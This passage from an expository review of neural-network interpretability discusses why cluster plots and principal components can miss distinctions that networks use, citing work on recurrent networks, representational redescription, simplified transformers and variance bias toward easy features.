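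Bullinaria expected similar conclusions for networks that use recurrent connections instead of a moving window. The standard methods plausibly have the same weaknesses there, but using the output weights is a less complete remedy, because a recurrent network's hidden state also affects later steps.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and its output depends only on the first. Its recurrent weights copy the second unit's activity into the first at the next step. The hidden states (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) then give the same output now but different outputs one step later. Projecting these two states onto the output weights would make them look identical.

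Something close to this happened in the three-unit network trained on Reber's grammar. The network had distinct hidden states for nodes 1 and 3, although its predictions for the next letter were similar at both nodes.

A researcher can extend the projection to cover effects on later outputs. If V holds the output weights and U the recurrent weights, a small change d in the hidden state changes the total input to the output units by Vd at the current step. One step later the change is VDUd, where D holds the slopes of the hidden units' S-shaped functions at that step. Each further step adds another factor of DU. A difference between hidden states is irrelevant to the output only if all these products are close to zero. Because the slopes depend on the inputs, the researcher has to repeat the calculation for different sequences. The calculation is also accurate only for small changes.

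### Knowledge in the system

Even when a distinction affects the output, the network may not be able to use it for any other purpose. The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith discussed this problem in an article on how children's knowledge changes. They wrote that what a trained network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system" (quoted in Dennett 1993, *Learning and Labeling*).

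In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) based their argument on a pattern that Karmiloff-Smith had found in many areas of child development. A young child can draw a person only by running through the whole routine. When asked to draw a man who doesn't exist, an older child can leave out a leg, and later can swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith explained the change by representational redescription, in which the mind re-encodes a skill it has already mastered in a form whose parts it can handle separately. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that an ordinary network stops learning once it has mastered a skill, which is the point at which a child begins to redescribe it.

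On this view, a cluster tree is the researcher's redescription. NETtalk's vowel–consonant split may affect every sound it produces, but NETtalk can't count the vowels in a word or swap them for consonants without new connections and more training. This objection would hold even if every branch of the tree were real and affected the output.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith considered whether a system could use cluster analysis internally to redescribe its representations, an idea they took from Finch and Chater. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, advised caution, writing that a cluster analysis gives one simplified snapshot of a complex structure and that other algorithms give different ones. Two moderately similar items can fall in the same main branch or in different ones depending on what else is in the set, while multidimensional scaling would preserve their moderate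 similarity.

Abrahamsen also questioned whether children need a new representation. A child who can draw a person already has separate concepts of a leg and an arm. To leave out a leg, the child may only need a process that uses the concept to find the right part of the drawing routine. She thought adding flexible processes was simpler than adding representations, but that only working models of both accounts, compared in detail with the data, could decide between them.

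Clark and Karmiloff-Smith saw language as one product of a deeper ability to redescribe knowledge, but Dennett suggested that language gives rise to this ability. In his account, children first repeat words such as "hot" without understanding them, and these labels later become objects they can store, compare and think about. He argued that a polar bear is skilled at dealing with snow but can't consider snow in general. He also warned against exaggerating how firmly knowledge is tied to one task, since a trained pianist probably learns an organ's pedals faster than a beginner does, despite having practised only with the hands.

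Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, tested the idea in networks that add hidden units during training and build later ones on earlier ones. Some of what the networks learned about counting helped them with related tasks. But when Brook trained networks on formal grammars with the same structure, the results suggested that learning carried over only if the sequences also looked alike, which should not have been necessary if the networks had extracted the structure in a reusable form.

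Nearly three decades after the original argument, McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, still agreed that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He described work with his former student Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity sets the connection weights of a second network. Another network can transform the pattern, for example from a strategy for winning a game to one for losing it. McClelland acknowledged that Lampinen was still doing the constructive part, whereas Karmiloff-Smith had expected the learner to do it.

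### Running a simplified transformer

Whether the structure in a plot is enough to produce the network's behaviour is a narrower question, and a researcher can test it more directly by replacing the hidden states with their simplified versions and running the network. Schellhammer and colleagues had done something similar when they turned groups of hidden states into an automaton, but the automaton lost the network's advantage over a simple table.

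Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues applied the test to transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). At each position in a text, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each position it can look back to. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

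Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. First, they used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries were largest. Separately, they grouped the original keys and queries with k-means and replaced each with the centre of its group.

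With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases the original could handle. The simplified keys and queries seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions the network needed for new strings.

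Simplified versions of larger transformers trained on Java code also matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The loss was greatest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. In the worst case, simplifying one part of the network reduced agreement to 75% on Java and 61% on the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the brackets.

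A plot can therefore pass a strong test on familiar data and still leave out something the network uses on other data. This may be partly because the directions came from training strings, which were nested at most ten deep. If so, including deeper strings when choosing the directions might partly fix this. But a distinction can also be too small to affect the leading directions, whatever data the researcher uses.

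### Easy and hard features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured how much the size of a distinction in the hidden layer depends on how easy the distinction is to compute. They trained layered networks with two outputs on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy output was a copy of one input, and the hard output was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two answers were independent, and the networks learned both perfectly, including on new lists.

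*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one. When the rest of the network received only these two components, it still answered the easy question perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better on the hard question.

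In the trained networks, as in the two-unit example at the start, a direction with little variance controlled an output. Large output weights can make up for a small difference in the hidden layer. If an output unit's weight vector is five times as long, two hidden states can be five times closer together, with a twenty-fifth of the variance, and still produce the same difference in output.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both features controlled the network's answers. For each feature, they calculated the average difference between hidden states with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, except when the change to the hard feature was very large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as its smaller variance would suggest.

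The imbalance arose partly because networks learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard one beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also work out whether a sum is odd through different intermediate steps, which spreads the variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs. Among features of the same difficulty, rarer ones also took up less variance than common ones.

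A simple classifier could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The most prominent pattern in a plot may therefore be the one that depends least on training. Similarly, the untrained recurrent networks grouped their states by the latest letter.

The bias toward easy features sometimes reverses. In one experiment with ResNets, which are image networks with shortcut connections between layers, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature in the simple networks. So a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that small components always hold the difficult features.

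NETtalk's tree probably has the usual bias toward easy and common distinctions, with vowels and consonants separated at the top. The rule for soft c is harder and applies to few words, so it would have little influence on the main branches even though the network learned it perfectly.

Comparing whole networks has the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between hidden states in one network with those in another. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks had similar trees, which may mainly show that all three represented the easiest distinctions strongly.

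Variance also affects what other networks can learn from a hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This bears on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's question, because a distinction that the network uses for its own output can still be hard for another system to learn.

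Projecting the last hidden layer onto the two output weight vectors, as Bullinaria did, would show both features clearly, because the network answers both questions correctly. The output weights don't apply directly to earlier layers, so a researcher has to find candidate directions there some other way. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better distance measure would solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance entirely would give equal weight to noise, and in their simple network all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on the answers.

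They illustrate the extreme case with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so the calculation can follow orderly steps while its internal states look meaningless to anyone without the key. This method is too slow for many uses, and they suggest that similar practical limits may lead trained networks towards more readable states.

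Changing the hidden state and observing the output gives stronger evidence than any plot, but Lampinen and colleagues point out two limits. Researchers usually choose which directions to change by clustering, regression or principal component analysis, so they may never test a distinction that those methods miss. A large change can also mask other influences on the output. If someone had moved the hidden state of Elman's network far enough along its second component to turn "chases" into "chase", the result would have shown that this component can control agreement, but not that the other 69 play no part in it.
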